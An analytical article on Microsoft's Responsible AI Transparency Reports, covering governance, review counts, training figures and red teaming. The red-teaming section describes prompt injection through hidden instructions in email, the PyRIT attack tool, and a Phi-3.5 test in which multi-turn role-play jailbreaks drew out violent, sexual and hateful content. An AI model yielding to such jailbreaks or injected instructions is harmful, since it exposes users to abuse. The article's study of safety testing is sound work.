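# What Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Reports Disclose

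## What the reports are and why Microsoft publishes them

Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Reports publicly describe how the company governs artificial intelligence, including the rules its teams work under, the tests they run and the products they review before release. Microsoft has published three so far. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) came out on May 1, 2024, the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) in June 2025, and the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) in September 2026. No law required the reports when the series began. The series goes back to the summer of 2023, when the Biden administration obtained public promises about safety from leading AI companies and Microsoft added several more of its own.

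### The White House commitments

The White House announced the promises on July 21, 2023. The signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a US privacy group. Each company undertook to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack its models on purpose ("red teaming") to look for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers;
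2. share information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
4. give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other means for users to recognize AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly what its models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
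7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

These commitments were voluntary, and the White House attached no penalties and appointed nobody to check compliance. The promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can in principle bring a deception case against a company that breaks any public promise, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a loosely worded one. The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

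On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, which had given federal agencies a long list of tasks in October 2023. The revocation did not formally affect the July commitments, because they were promises by companies and not an instruction from the president. But the administration that had asked for them was gone, and their practical force has since depended largely on whether each signer still treats them as binding.

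### Microsoft's own promise

The promise to report every year comes from a list of fourteen commitments that Microsoft (2023) published separately on July 19, 2023, not from the eight White House commitments. Some of the fourteen overlap with the White House text. Others go further, such as support for a licensing regime for highly capable models and for a national registry of high-risk AI systems. Item 13 commits Microsoft to publishing a report every year that tells people outside the company about its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" in keeping AI responsible and safe.

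Further down, Microsoft says the report will cover how its governance systems work and develop, and will include case studies of responsible AI measures in practice. In a separate list of cybersecurity commitments, Microsoft adds that the report will include cybersecurity measures and information "as appropriate".

This commitment is loosely specified. The word "performance" suggests results, but the detailed text requires only a description of the governance system and some examples. Microsoft did not promise incident figures, test results for every model, or a tally of progress on its other thirteen commitments, so a report could meet the commitment with very few numbers.

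In 2023, Microsoft justified reporting by arguing that transparency reports had already proved effective at holding companies to account and helping the public follow progress toward goals. It added that if the whole industry adopted them, they would record how responsible AI practice was maturing.

Microsoft's annual report is about the company, while the sixth White House commitment concerns reports about individual models. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people use the same name for both. The Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group, summarizes the commitment as a promise to publish "transparency reports" on the capabilities, limitations and proper uses of AI systems. In Microsoft's 2023 list, item 10 covers documentation for particular models and applications, and item 13 covers the yearly report. Omitting a model's test results from an edition of the annual report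 therefore does not by itself break the sixth commitment, because Microsoft may have published them in the model's own documentation.

Press accounts differ on whether the first edition was part of Microsoft's agreement with the White House. Gizmodo treated it as part of the agreement, while Compliance Week relayed the company's view that its disclosures went further. The company's view is accurate. On the day the commitments were announced, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed all of them in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) and said the company was "independently committing to several others". The post makes the distinction slightly less clear, however, by including the publication of transparency reports among the practices that the White House commitments promote.

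### The three editions

| Published | Signed by | Length | Period covered | Stated audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2024 | Brad Smith, vice chair and president; Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer | 39 numbered pages | Mainly 2023, with some items from early 2024 | The public, private organizations, non-profits and governing bodies |
| June 20, 2025 | Teresa Hutson, corporate vice president; Natasha Crampton | Over 60 pages | Mainly 2024, with some items from early 2025 | "Stakeholders around the world", with most attention to customers and partners |
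| September 2026 | Natasha Crampton | Over 60 pages | Mainly July 2025 to June 2026, with some figures for calendar 2025 | No explicit list; the foreword dwells on customers and partners |

MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* (2025) gives the date of the 2025 edition. Microsoft has produced one edition per calendar year, as promised, though the interval grew from nearly fourteen months between the first two to about fifteen between the last two. The change in reporting period matters more to anyone following the figures. The yearly count of generative AI reviews stops at the end of December 2024 in the 2025 edition and starts in July 2025 in the 2026 edition, so neither count covers the first half of 2025.

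The intended reader has also changed. In the 2024 edition, Smith and Crampton wrote of holding the company accountable and earning the public's trust. A year later, Hutson and Crampton opened with customers who were eager to learn how Microsoft had scaled its program, and argued that trustworthy AI is good for business. They cited a survey by the research firm IDC in which over 30% of respondents named a lack of governance and risk management solutions as the top barrier to adopting AI. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft mentions the report when discussing how it gives customers "clarity and confidence", and notes that organizations in regulated sectors still want assurance from their AI suppliers. Microsoft sells AI to such organizations, so a report that reassures them is commercially useful, which may explain why the series has continued better than the 2023 promise does.

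The promise is less visible in the later editions. The 2024 edition mentions the White House three times. In the foreword, Smith and Crampton call the annual report a step that "reached beyond" the commitments, a phrase repeated in Microsoft's launch post, *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*. A passage on red teaming describes plans for outside testing of highly capable models as consistent with the commitments, and a timeline lists them under 2023. In the two later editions, the forewords, key takeaways and chapters on governance, testing and safeguards do not mention the White House. Neither do the posts that launched them, Hutson and Crampton's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026).

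Microsoft mostly cites laws in their place. The 2025 edition spends several pages on the European Union's AI Act, and the 2026 edition adds a California statute on training data. Microsoft also says that its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy for the most severe risks, originated in a later set of voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. In 2026, Crampton still writes of an "ongoing commitment to sharing information", but doesn't tie it to any earlier text. Readers who want to compare the later editions with what Microsoft promised in 2023 have to find the list of promises elsewhere.

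### How Microsoft arranges the material

All three editions use four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The headings come from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. In item 4 of the 2023 list of commitments, Microsoft promises to implement the framework and to attest to customers that it does so.

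Governing means setting the rules and deciding who is responsible for what. To map risks, a product team uses a written impact assessment, an analysis of security threats and red teaming to identify what could go wrong. Measuring means quantifying those risks, for instance how often a system produces harmful output and how much a safeguard lowers that rate. Managing involves safeguards such as content filters, standing instructions to the model and notices to users, along with gradual release and monitoring afterwards. Teams are supposed to repeat this cycle, including after release.

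The 2024 edition describes a simple case in which Microsoft's reviewers noticed that chatbots could give plausible but wrong answers to questions outside their source material. A chatbot for questions about workplace benefits, for example, should not answer questions about an employee's performance. Once a team has mapped that risk, it can measure how closely the answers follow the source documents, which Microsoft calls groundedness. It can then manage the risk by instructing the model which questions to answer, connecting it to the right documents and keeping private data separate.

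The layout around this core has changed. The 2024 and 2025 editions share four sections, on building AI, deciding on releases, supporting customers, and learning and growing. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft opens with five trends in the field, merges building and releasing into one section, and adds a separate stage for work after release and a new section on its own use of AI. As a result, the same topic is not always in the same place across the three editions.

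### Who does what

The board of directors oversees responsible AI through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which receives regular progress reports and gives guidance. The main executive forum is the Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The council meets quarterly, and its members include corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft calls these vice presidents the accountable executives for their groups' adherence to its policies.

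The Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, writes the policies, defines roles across the company and runs the Sensitive Uses review. This review looks more closely at any AI system whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or infringe human rights. Generative AI products and features also go through a release review. Internal experts examine the team's tests and safeguards and can ask for more before launch.

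In the product groups, employees called Responsible AI champions help their colleagues apply the rules day to day. Division leads coordinate the work and keep the vice presidents informed. The champions program began in 2020, and Microsoft added the layers above it later as the network grew.

In the 2025 edition, Microsoft also explains how it develops a new internal policy. The Office of Responsible AI identifies the need for one from new regulation, release reviews, red-team findings or incidents. It drafts the policy in consultation with researchers, engineers and lawyers, while a separate engineering team builds the accompanying tools and technical instructions. Product teams then preview the policy before it takes effect.

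All of these bodies belong to Microsoft, and Smith both co-leads the Council and signed the first edition. That is normal for corporate governance, but it limits what the description can establish. The governance chapters explain who is supposed to decide, but none of the three gives an example of a decision by the board committee or the Council, such as a release that either stopped or delayed. The 2026 edition mentions one channel for dissent, a whistleblower policy and process that Microsoft updated over the previous year, partly to cover concerns about AI.

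### The Responsible AI Standard

These people apply a rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019, published a revised one in 2022, and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. It later added separate guidance on matters such as persistent memory and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

In the 2026 edition, Microsoft reports that it has rebuilt the Standard, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams taking part. The new version has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers, and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses internally or externally. The Developer Chapter separates models, the platform services on which people build, and finished applications. Core requirements apply at each of these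 layers, beginning with a duty to "know" the technology by identifying which of its capabilities or uses need extra assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as the most capable models, agents, or chatbots that hold open-ended personal conversations. For these chatbots, a new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires techniques to prevent humanlike behavior, limits meant to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled, and stronger safeguards for young people. Microsoft separates core and scenario requirements so that it can quickly revise the latter as the technology or the law changes, without reopening the whole document. The edition contains only a two-page outline of the new Standard, so readers can see how Microsoft has arranged the requirements but cannot check a particular product against them.

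## Counts of release reviews, training and staff

Microsoft applies the Responsible AI Standard to new products mainly through two reviews before release. The generative AI release review covers generative products and features. The Sensitive Uses review covers any AI, generative or not, that could seriously harm people. Some products go through both. Most of the governance figures in the transparency reports are counts of these reviews. The rest concern training and, in the 2024 edition only, the number of people who work on responsible AI.

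### How a generative AI release review works

The product team does most of the work before the review, by mapping, measuring and managing its product's risks. In 2024, Microsoft moved the paperwork for these steps into a single internal workflow tool, so that teams could find all the Standard's requirements in one place. The tool also contains screening questions about practices that the EU's AI Act bans, such as social scoring. Microsoft first sent these questions to teams with systems already on the market and had specialists read the answers. It then kept the questions in the tool for new systems.

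By 2026, Microsoft had automated the next step, deciding how much scrutiny a release needs. An employee answers a few factual questions about the technology, and rules then assign a risk level and direct the employee to a matching set of requirements. Microsoft says this helps non-experts understand the initial risks of what they are building and helps "right-size" the requirements. Factual questions have an advantage over asking a team to rate the danger of its own product, but a wrong answer or a badly written rule could still subject a risky release to requirements that are too light. Microsoft says it added quality controls to guard against this, but it doesn't publish the questions, the rules, or how often the controls catch a mistake.

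Responsible AI champions and other colleagues often help a team prepare its documents and choose suitable tests. Experts from outside the team then examine the evidence. They can accept the team's approach, recommend improvements or impose further requirements. According to Microsoft's 2024 report, if the reviewers find gaps, they work with the product team and its leaders until they agree on more safeguards and next steps. The product then launches, often to a limited group of users at first.

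It is less clear how far this review is binding and how far it is advisory. In 2024, Microsoft wrote that senior experts could set "requirements" before launch. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft says that teams submit cases "to receive guidance", but it also describes the reviews as a way to verify that teams have dealt with risks before release. Both descriptions can be true, since a reviewer may advise on most points and insist on a few. Microsoft does not say who decides when a product team and a reviewer disagree.

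### How a Sensitive Uses review works

Microsoft set up the Sensitive Uses program in 2017, before the generative AI boom, and its case counts start in 2019. Employees must report a system if its reasonably foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria, which concern legal status or life opportunities, serious injury, and human rights. Microsoft's examples are a system that prioritizes access to healthcare, a safety alert system in an industrial workplace, and computer vision in public spaces that might limit the right to assemble.

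The criteria cover misuse as well as intended use, so a team cannot avoid review by saying it designed the product for something harmless. They are also broad, so applying them requires judgment. For example, a general-purpose assistant could affect someone's job prospects in many indirect ways, and somebody has to decide when that possibility is serious enough for review.

The product team makes a first assessment and submits the project, ideally early in development. The Sensitive Uses team confirms whether the project meets the criteria, then works with the product team to identify the main risks. Sensitive Uses team members come from fields including engineering, law, social science and user research. For the hardest cases, they can consult the Sensitive Uses Panel, a group from research, policy and engineering with expertise in areas such as human rights and privacy.

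The review ends with requirements written for that project, which often go beyond the Standard's general rules. They can include extra tests, product changes, human approval of the system's output or closer monitoring after launch. Microsoft does not approve a system that falls within a restricted use. In the 2026 edition, it states that deployments of other companies' AI applications in restricted categories "cannot proceed", while sensitive ones go to review to determine whether they need more safeguards. For its own systems, Microsoft had earlier added restricted uses to match the practices the EU bans.

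Cases also influence later policy. When several involve the same new problem, the team writes guidance for engineers before Microsoft has a formal rule. In 2024 it drafted such guidance on audio systems, image editing and AI agents.

### The figures in the three editions

The table below gives counts of reviews, training, staff and related customer support. A dash means that Microsoft gives no comparable figure where it discusses the subject.

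| Measure | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI release cases | – | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Sensitive Uses cases in the latest period | 300 in 2023 | – | More than 450, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Sensitive Uses cases since 2019 | More than 900 | – | More than 1,900 |
| Generative AI as a share of Sensitive Uses cases | Nearly 70% | 77% | – |
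| Agentic AI as a share of Sensitive Uses cases | – | – | More than 30% |
| Custom solutions for customers as a share of Sensitive Uses cases | – | – | Nearly 30% |
| Employees who completed the compulsory conduct course | 99% by December 31, 2023 | 99% by January 22, 2025 | 99%, no date |
| Attendance at optional training | More than 100,000 employees at AI events in 2023 | 6,798 attendees at seven responsible AI sessions; 1,020 people at a live responsible AI event | More than 4,000 attendees at over 45 responsible AI sessions since January 2026; over 3,000 engineers at workshops on threats to agents |
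| Internal hackathon projects | More than 11,000 on AI, no period stated | 738 on AI with a responsible AI element in 2024 | – |
| Learning resources on AI for employees | – | – | More than 500 in 2025 |
| People working on responsible AI | More than 400, over half of them full-time | – | – |
| Responsible AI champions | More than 140 | – | – |
| Documents on the limits and proper uses of products | 33 Transparency Notes since 2019 | 40 Transparency Notes since 2019 | 20 application and platform cards since January 2026 |
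| Responsible AI tools for customers | 30 tools with more than 100 features | 30 tools with more than 155 features | – |

Only the conduct course has a figure that measures the same thing in all three editions. Microsoft gives the number of generative AI releases in two editions and the yearly number of Sensitive Uses cases in a different pair. The 2025 edition has several pages on Sensitive Uses. It gives the share of cases that involved generative AI (77%) and describes trends by industry, but it omits the total, so a reader of that edition alone can't tell how many cases there were.

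### The missing half-year

Generative AI release cases almost doubled between the two periods, which begin eighteen months apart, in January 2024 and July 2025. That is an increase of about 55% a year. Yearly Sensitive Uses cases rose from 300 to more than 450 over two and a half years, or roughly 18% a year. Microsoft does not explain why it changed from calendar years to years that start in July, but the new period matches its financial year, which may be the only reason.

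Neither yearly count includes cases from January to June 2025, but the cumulative totals for Sensitive Uses allow an estimate for a longer period that includes those months. Microsoft had received more than 900 submissions when it wrote the 2024 edition and had processed more than 1,900 by the 2026 edition. Subtracting the 900 and the latest year's 450 from the 1,900 leaves about 550 for the eighteen months from January 2024 to June 2025.

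How many of those belong to the missing half-year depends on how the cases were spread:

- If they arrived at an even pace, about 367 came in 2024 and 183 in the first half of 2025.
- If the missing half-year already had the pace of the following twelve months, it had about 225 cases, which leaves 325 for 2024.
- If 2024 was no busier than 2023, with 300 cases, the missing half-year had about 250.

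A fair central estimate is therefore about 180 to 250, but the inputs are rounded. If Microsoft rounded each of them down to the nearest fifty, the 550 could be between about 450 and 600, and the half-year figure between 150 and 300. The calculation also assumes that the first total stops at the end of 2023, which Microsoft does not state, and that "received" and "processed" submissions are the same.

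No such check is possible for generative AI releases, because Microsoft has never published a cumulative total. At the 2024 pace, the half-year would have had about 650 cases, and at the pace of the latest period it would have had about 1,250. The true number is probably between these estimates, but this is only an interpolation.

The Sensitive Uses cases missing from the yearly figures are included in the 1,900, so nothing here suggests that Microsoft hid anything. But adding up the yearly figures will undercount the program's work, and comparing them as if they were for consecutive years will overstate how fast it has grown.

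### What counts as a case

The 2,500 cases cannot be read as 2,500 new AI products, because Microsoft does not define what counts as a case. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft says more teams were submitting cases because they had upgraded the model behind an existing application, added image or audio capabilities, or extended support to more languages. One product can therefore produce several cases in a year, and a single case may cover a large launch with many features.

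Microsoft also describes the figure in three ways within the 2026 edition. In the key takeaways and the chapter on trends, it reports nearly 2,500 reviews. In a summary of its risk management, it says it "assessed" nearly 2,500 releases, and in the detailed passage on release reviews, it says employees "submitted" nearly 2,500 cases. These counts would be identical only if reviewers finished every case within the year and teams withdrew or merged none, which is unlikely in a process of this size. Readers cannot tell whether the difference is small enough for "nearly 2,500" to describe all three counts.

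The safest reading is that both yearly figures count submissions. Microsoft uses that word in the most detailed passage of the 2026 edition and also used it for the 1,300 cases in 2024, so the comparison between the two periods is at least between counts of the same thing.

The same ambiguity affects Sensitive Uses, where Microsoft refers variously to cases submitted, processed and reviewed. It may matter more here because the Sensitive Uses team first decides whether a submission meets the criteria, and presumably some don't. A count of submissions would give equal weight to one the team rejects after a short look and one that leads to months of work with the product team.

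Microsoft's figures for AI agents contain a larger inconsistency. In its risk management summary, Microsoft reports that 30% of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases were agentic, which would be about 750. In the trends chapter and the detailed passage on Sensitive Uses, it applies the share, given as "over 30%" or "more than 30%", to the 450 Sensitive Uses cases, which would be about 135. Both could be right, since agents could make up a similar share of each group. But an editing slip seems more likely, because the summary gives no agentic share for Sensitive Uses and the two fuller passages give none for releases in general. The Sensitive Uses figure is better supported because it appears twice and the detailed passage explains that it includes agents that operate a computer, other agentic experiences, and autonomy in productivity software. Until Microsoft clarifies which group the share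 describes, the figure of 750 agentic releases is not established.

### From percentages to cases

Several of the percentages describe small groups. Custom solutions, which Microsoft builds for particular customers, made up nearly 30% of the 450 Sensitive Uses cases, or about 135. Nearly 21% of these were in healthcare and life sciences, or about 28 cases in a year. Another 10%, or 13 or 14 cases, were in financial services. Microsoft does not name the industries of the remaining 93 or so.

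The 21% is a share of custom projects only, so the 28 health cases do not include health features in Microsoft's own products. Applying the 21% to all Sensitive Uses cases would wrongly give about 95. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft reports that health and life sciences accounted for more Sensitive Uses cases than any other field, but gives no number. The total number of health cases is therefore unknown for both periods.

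The earlier shares for generative AI can be converted to counts in the same way. Nearly 70% of 300 cases in 2023 is about 210. Microsoft published no total for 2024, but the estimates above, of 300 to 367 cases, would put the 77% share at roughly 230 to 280. The 2026 edition gives no equivalent share, perhaps because generative AI had become so common that the category no longer distinguished cases.

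The two yearly counts also give a rough idea of how selective the Sensitive Uses review is. In the latest period there were about 18 Sensitive Uses cases for every 100 generative AI release cases. If each release produces at most one Sensitive Uses case, the share of generative releases that received this closer review was probably below 18%, because some Sensitive Uses cases involve no generative AI. At least four out of five generative releases would then have gone through the general review alone. That may be reasonable, since a new language for a writing aid does not need the scrutiny of a tool for radiologists. But it means that the automatic routing, about which Microsoft discloses little, determines how most releases are reviewed.

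### Training and staff

The 99% training figure is the share of employees who completed Microsoft's compulsory business conduct course, formerly called Standards of Business Conduct and now called Trust Code. The course covers business ethics in general and includes material on responsible AI. Almost every employee has therefore met the basic ideas, but the figure doesn't measure what they learned or whether engineers changed their work as a result. It has been 99% in every edition, so it has almost no room to rise and is of little use for measuring progress.

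Figures on optional training would be more informative about engineers and specialists, but Microsoft describes this training differently in each edition. The 2024 edition reports that 100,000 employees attended events about AI of all kinds. The 2025 edition reports 6,798 attendees across seven sessions on responsible AI, about 970 per session, and may count the same person several times. The 2026 edition reports more than 4,000 attendees across over 45 sessions, or around 90 per session. These sessions belonged to another program and covered only part of a year, so the lower average does not show that interest declined. The most informative figure is probably the more than 3,000 engineers who attended internal workshops on agentic threat modeling, because it connects a specific new risk with the people who have to deal with it.

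Staffing figures stop after the 2024 edition. Microsoft reports that the number of people working on responsible AI grew by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 to more than 400. More than half worked on it full-time, so there were at least 200 full-time staff. They included researchers, engineers, policy specialists and red-teamers, but Microsoft does not say how many reviewed releases. There were more than 140 responsible AI champions, over 50 of whom had joined during 2023. In later editions, Microsoft describes new roles and further investment in this community.

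This gap matters most among the programme counts because release cases nearly doubled in the meantime, from 1,300 to 2,500. At around 250 working days a year, that is an increase from about five cases a day to about ten. Microsoft may have hired enough reviewers to keep reviews equally thorough, relied on better tools and better-prepared teams, or given more releases a lighter review. The 2026 edition mentions simpler processes, automatic routing and "rigor and efficiency", which suggests that at least some of the extra capacity came from changes in method. Such changes can improve reviews by freeing experts for difficult cases, but they can also make reviews less thorough. Readers can't tell which happened without the number of reviewers or the time they spend on each case.

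### No figures on outcomes

The accounts of the two reviews in all three editions omit how many releases Microsoft refused, delayed or changed, how many cases reviewers sent back for more work or teams withdrew, and how long a review took on average. The case studies describe changes that teams made before launch, so reviews do affect some products. But those products all reached users, and Microsoft chose which ones to write about.

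A count of reviews cannot show how strict they are. Suppose two companies each review 2,500 releases in a year. One approves all of them within a day without asking for changes. The other refuses 50, postpones 300 and requires new safeguards in 1,000 more. If the first company then cuts its requirements and teams submit more cases because approval is easier, its count will rise even though its standards have fallen.

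A refusal rate would help, but it would also need careful reading. A low rate could mean that reviewers approve everything, or that teams know the rules, drop hopeless ideas early and fix problems before submission, which is what Microsoft's network of champions is supposed to achieve. A high rate might reflect strict reviewers or careless teams. The number of releases that changed because of a review would be more useful, especially if Microsoft separated small edits to a notice from new technical safeguards. It would be better still to know how often a release that passed review later caused the kind of incident that the review should have caught.

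Microsoft also does not report how many generative AI releases should have had one of these required reviews, or how many launched without one. Detecting Sensitive Uses cases depends partly on employees recognizing and reporting risky projects. The automatic questions should make detection more reliable, at least for teams that answer them. An audit of a sample of launched products would show how many cases the system misses, but Microsoft does not report one alongside the counts.

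The counts still seem worth publishing, and Microsoft seems to deserve some credit for them, because even a strict review process can't protect anyone if nobody uses it. A company with a review process only on paper would struggle to produce 2,500 cases in a year, or to break down its Sensitive Uses cases by technology and industry. The mix has also shifted plausibly as Microsoft's products changed, from generative AI in 2023 to multimodal systems in 2024 and agents more recently. Together with the published criteria and the descriptions of individual reviews, this is good evidence that the process exists and that many teams use it.

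Microsoft probably holds much of the data needed to answer the harder questions. In September 2024 it released an internal dashboard that tracks how many teams have joined the workflow tool and whether they have completed the requirements. Microsoft says that by 2026 its tools combined risk assessments, test results and incident data so that leaders could follow "risk trends and compliance progress". Publishing everything could reveal business plans through details of refused products, and might lead teams to submit fewer borderline cases. Yearly totals for cases approved without changes, approved with new requirements, postponed and refused would avoid most of these problems, because they need not identify any product.

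## Red teaming and automated tests

Microsoft's reviewers use red teaming and automated measurement to decide whether to release a system. In automated measurement, software sends the system many prompts and counts how often it gives a harmful answer. Red teaming is better at finding new problems, while measurement can estimate how common a known problem is. Microsoft has published yearly counts of its red team's work and a few measured rates, the most detailed of which are for Phi, its family of small language models.

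### The AI Red Team

Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018. The team began with security, simulating the methods of determined attackers. By the 2024 report, it also tested for failures that ordinary users might encounter by accident, such as stereotyped content.

The team tests both models and applications. Attacking a model on its own shows what it can do and how someone could misuse it, which helps engineers design safeguards for every application that uses it. An application adds filters, standing instructions and connections to data, which can reduce or increase the risk. A filter may block a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give, but giving the model access to a user's email creates the risk that it will follow hostile instructions hidden in a message, an attack known as prompt injection.

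The AI Red Team works independently of product teams and tests the systems Microsoft considers riskiest. Product teams do their own red teaming on other systems, with tools and guidance from that team. One tool is PyRIT, which Microsoft open-sourced in February 2024. It can write attack prompts, disguise them with encodings, score the answers, and have one language model hold a full conversation with another.

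### Operations by edition

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations by the AI Red Team | No count in the passage on red teaming | 67 in 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 |
| Stated coverage | Independent red teaming of generative applications that Microsoft considers high-risk | Every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every Phi model | No claim to have tested every model of any kind |
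| Outside testers | NewsGuard, on one product; plans for outside testing of highly capable models | External red teams, on the voice feature of Copilot | Ten general firms; eight firms and government institutes for severe risks |

In the 2026 edition, Microsoft describes the latest figure as a 1.5-fold increase. This matches the two counts, since 67 times 1.5 is 100.5. Both counts cover calendar years, so they don't have the gap in the first half of 2025 that affects the counts of release reviews.

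An operation is a single red-team engagement, but Microsoft doesn't define its limits in either edition. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), a research paper on the Phi models, describes an example. In August 2024, Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-MoE, a model with better support for languages other than English, and the AI Red Team carried out one additional operation on it. Fluent speakers tested the model by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. They translated the same harmful requests into each language, tried well-known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and drew the model into role-play over several turns.

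The model usually refused direct requests and resisted the common jailbreaks in all four languages. Role-play worked much better, and the testers used it to obtain sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English. The model often refused in English when the request was in another language.

All of that counts as one operation, and a short check of a new feature in an existing product might too. The Phi-3 team sent successive versions of its models to the AI Red Team over several rounds, and Microsoft may have counted these rounds as one operation or as several. In 2024 the AI Red Team also ran what Microsoft calls research operations, to study new capabilities such as those of AI agents, and it is unclear from the edition whether the 67 operations include them.

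The number of operations therefore doesn't measure coverage. Coverage depends on how many of the products that needed testing the team tested, how many of the risks, languages and types of input it tested within each product, and how thoroughly it tested them. Suppose a team runs ten operations on ten small text features in English, and the next year runs five on systems that accept speech and images in eight languages. The count has halved, but the team may have covered more. The increase from 67 operations to more than 100 is good evidence that the AI Red Team was busier in 2025, but it could also reflect narrower operations.

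The count also omits what the team found, and the Phi-3.5 operation shows why that matters. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft reports that the model sometimes refused in English, though the researchers had described this as happening often, and that safety training had improved refusals even against jailbreaks. That edition's account of Phi-3.5 leaves out the role-play weakness, the most serious result in the paper. Microsoft also says that using less widely spoken languages to get around safeguards was one of the practices "key to the hardening of Phi 3.5", but the researchers caution in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* that the AI Red Team did not test such languages extensively. Both statements could be true if a little of this testing proved very useful, but someone who read only the 2025 edition would probably assume the team had done more of it.

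Microsoft appears to disclose at least some bad results. In the same edition, it reports that the Phi-4 models were more likely to give undesirable answers when testers manipulated the context or used persuasion, and that persuasion worked mostly in French and Italian.

### How much the team covers

In 2024 there were 67 red team operations and more than 1,300 generative AI release cases, or about one operation for every 19 cases. Estimates for 2025 range from 1,900 to 2,500 cases, depending on the missing half-year, which gives roughly one operation for every 19 to 25 cases. Red team operations therefore seem to have grown about as fast as release cases, or a little more slowly.

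The other releases may still have been tested, since product teams do their own red teaming, automated tests cover many systems, and a single operation on a model can inform dozens of products that use it. But the choice of what to send to the AI Red Team seems important, and Microsoft describes it only in general terms. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft says the team tests "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios".

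The 2025 edition makes a much stronger claim, that the 67 operations included every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and every Phi model released. A single counterexample would disprove it. An outsider can at least list the Phi releases and look for an account of red teaming in their technical documents. The claim about OpenAI's models is harder to check, because Microsoft does not define "flagship" or list the models it means. A smaller version of a well-known model might not qualify. The claim also does not cover models from other companies that Microsoft offers.

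The 2026 edition does not repeat the claim or replace it with a similar one. Microsoft says that its central teams "play a critical role" in evaluating more capable general-purpose models, generative AI and systems that meet the Sensitive Uses criteria, which could be true even if they test only some of the models and systems in each category. Microsoft may have kept up full coverage without mentioning it. It had also begun to release models under a new name, MAI, so the old wording would no longer have covered all its important models. The reports include a coverage claim for 2024 but not for 2025, even though the number of operations rose.

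### Outside testers

In the 2024 edition, Microsoft said it planned outside testing for dangers in areas including biology and cybersecurity. In the 2026 edition, it reports having worked over the previous year with ten firms that specialize in general AI risk and red teaming. It also worked with eight firms and government research institutes that have expertise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft does not name the eighteen organizations, say which models each tested, or report any of their findings.

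In May 2026, Microsoft also announced that it had signed a collaboration agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a memorandum of understanding with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies that evaluate AI. Evaluators with national security expertise can examine how Microsoft's models and systems behave under difficult conditions, including attempts to get around safeguards, and give the company feedback it can act on. The two bodies may be among the eight specialist partners, so adding them to the eighteen could count them twice.

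Both agreements also cover research on testing methods. The American research covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and whether systems follow safety instructions when the stakes are high. The British research covers cybersecurity and the reliability of AI agents. Microsoft has separate research agreements with the Australian government, on overreliance and emotional dependence on chatbots, and with the Singaporean government, on subjects that include safety in Southeast Asian languages.

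These arrangements could make Microsoft's testing considerably better, since government evaluators may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a company does not. But they add little to what the public can check, because the 2026 edition includes no findings from either institute and no promise to publish any. There are good reasons to withhold some of this material, as a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. Without describing any attacks, though, Microsoft could list the models that outsiders tested, say whether testing took place before release, and state how many serious problems it fixed as a result.

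Another program, the External Red Team Alliance, gives unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft hopes the alliance's members will contribute to red teaming where the company needs specialized knowledge. For now, the program is better described as research funding than as testing of Microsoft's products.

The outside testing that produced the most public material was a competition in which more than 800 participants attacked a simulated email program that included an AI assistant. They submitted over 200,000 prompts, which the organizers compiled into a public dataset that researchers can use to test defenses against prompt injection. Because the target was a simulation, the results don't show how often such attacks succeed against Microsoft's own email products.

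The 2024 edition is the latest to report an outside organization's test of a real product. NewsGuard, an organization of journalists that rates news sources, tried to make Microsoft Designer, an image generator, illustrate well-known false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. Microsoft reports that 12% of the 275 resulting images (33) contained problematic content. If the images were a random sample of what such prompts produce, the underlying rate would probably be between about 8% and 16%.

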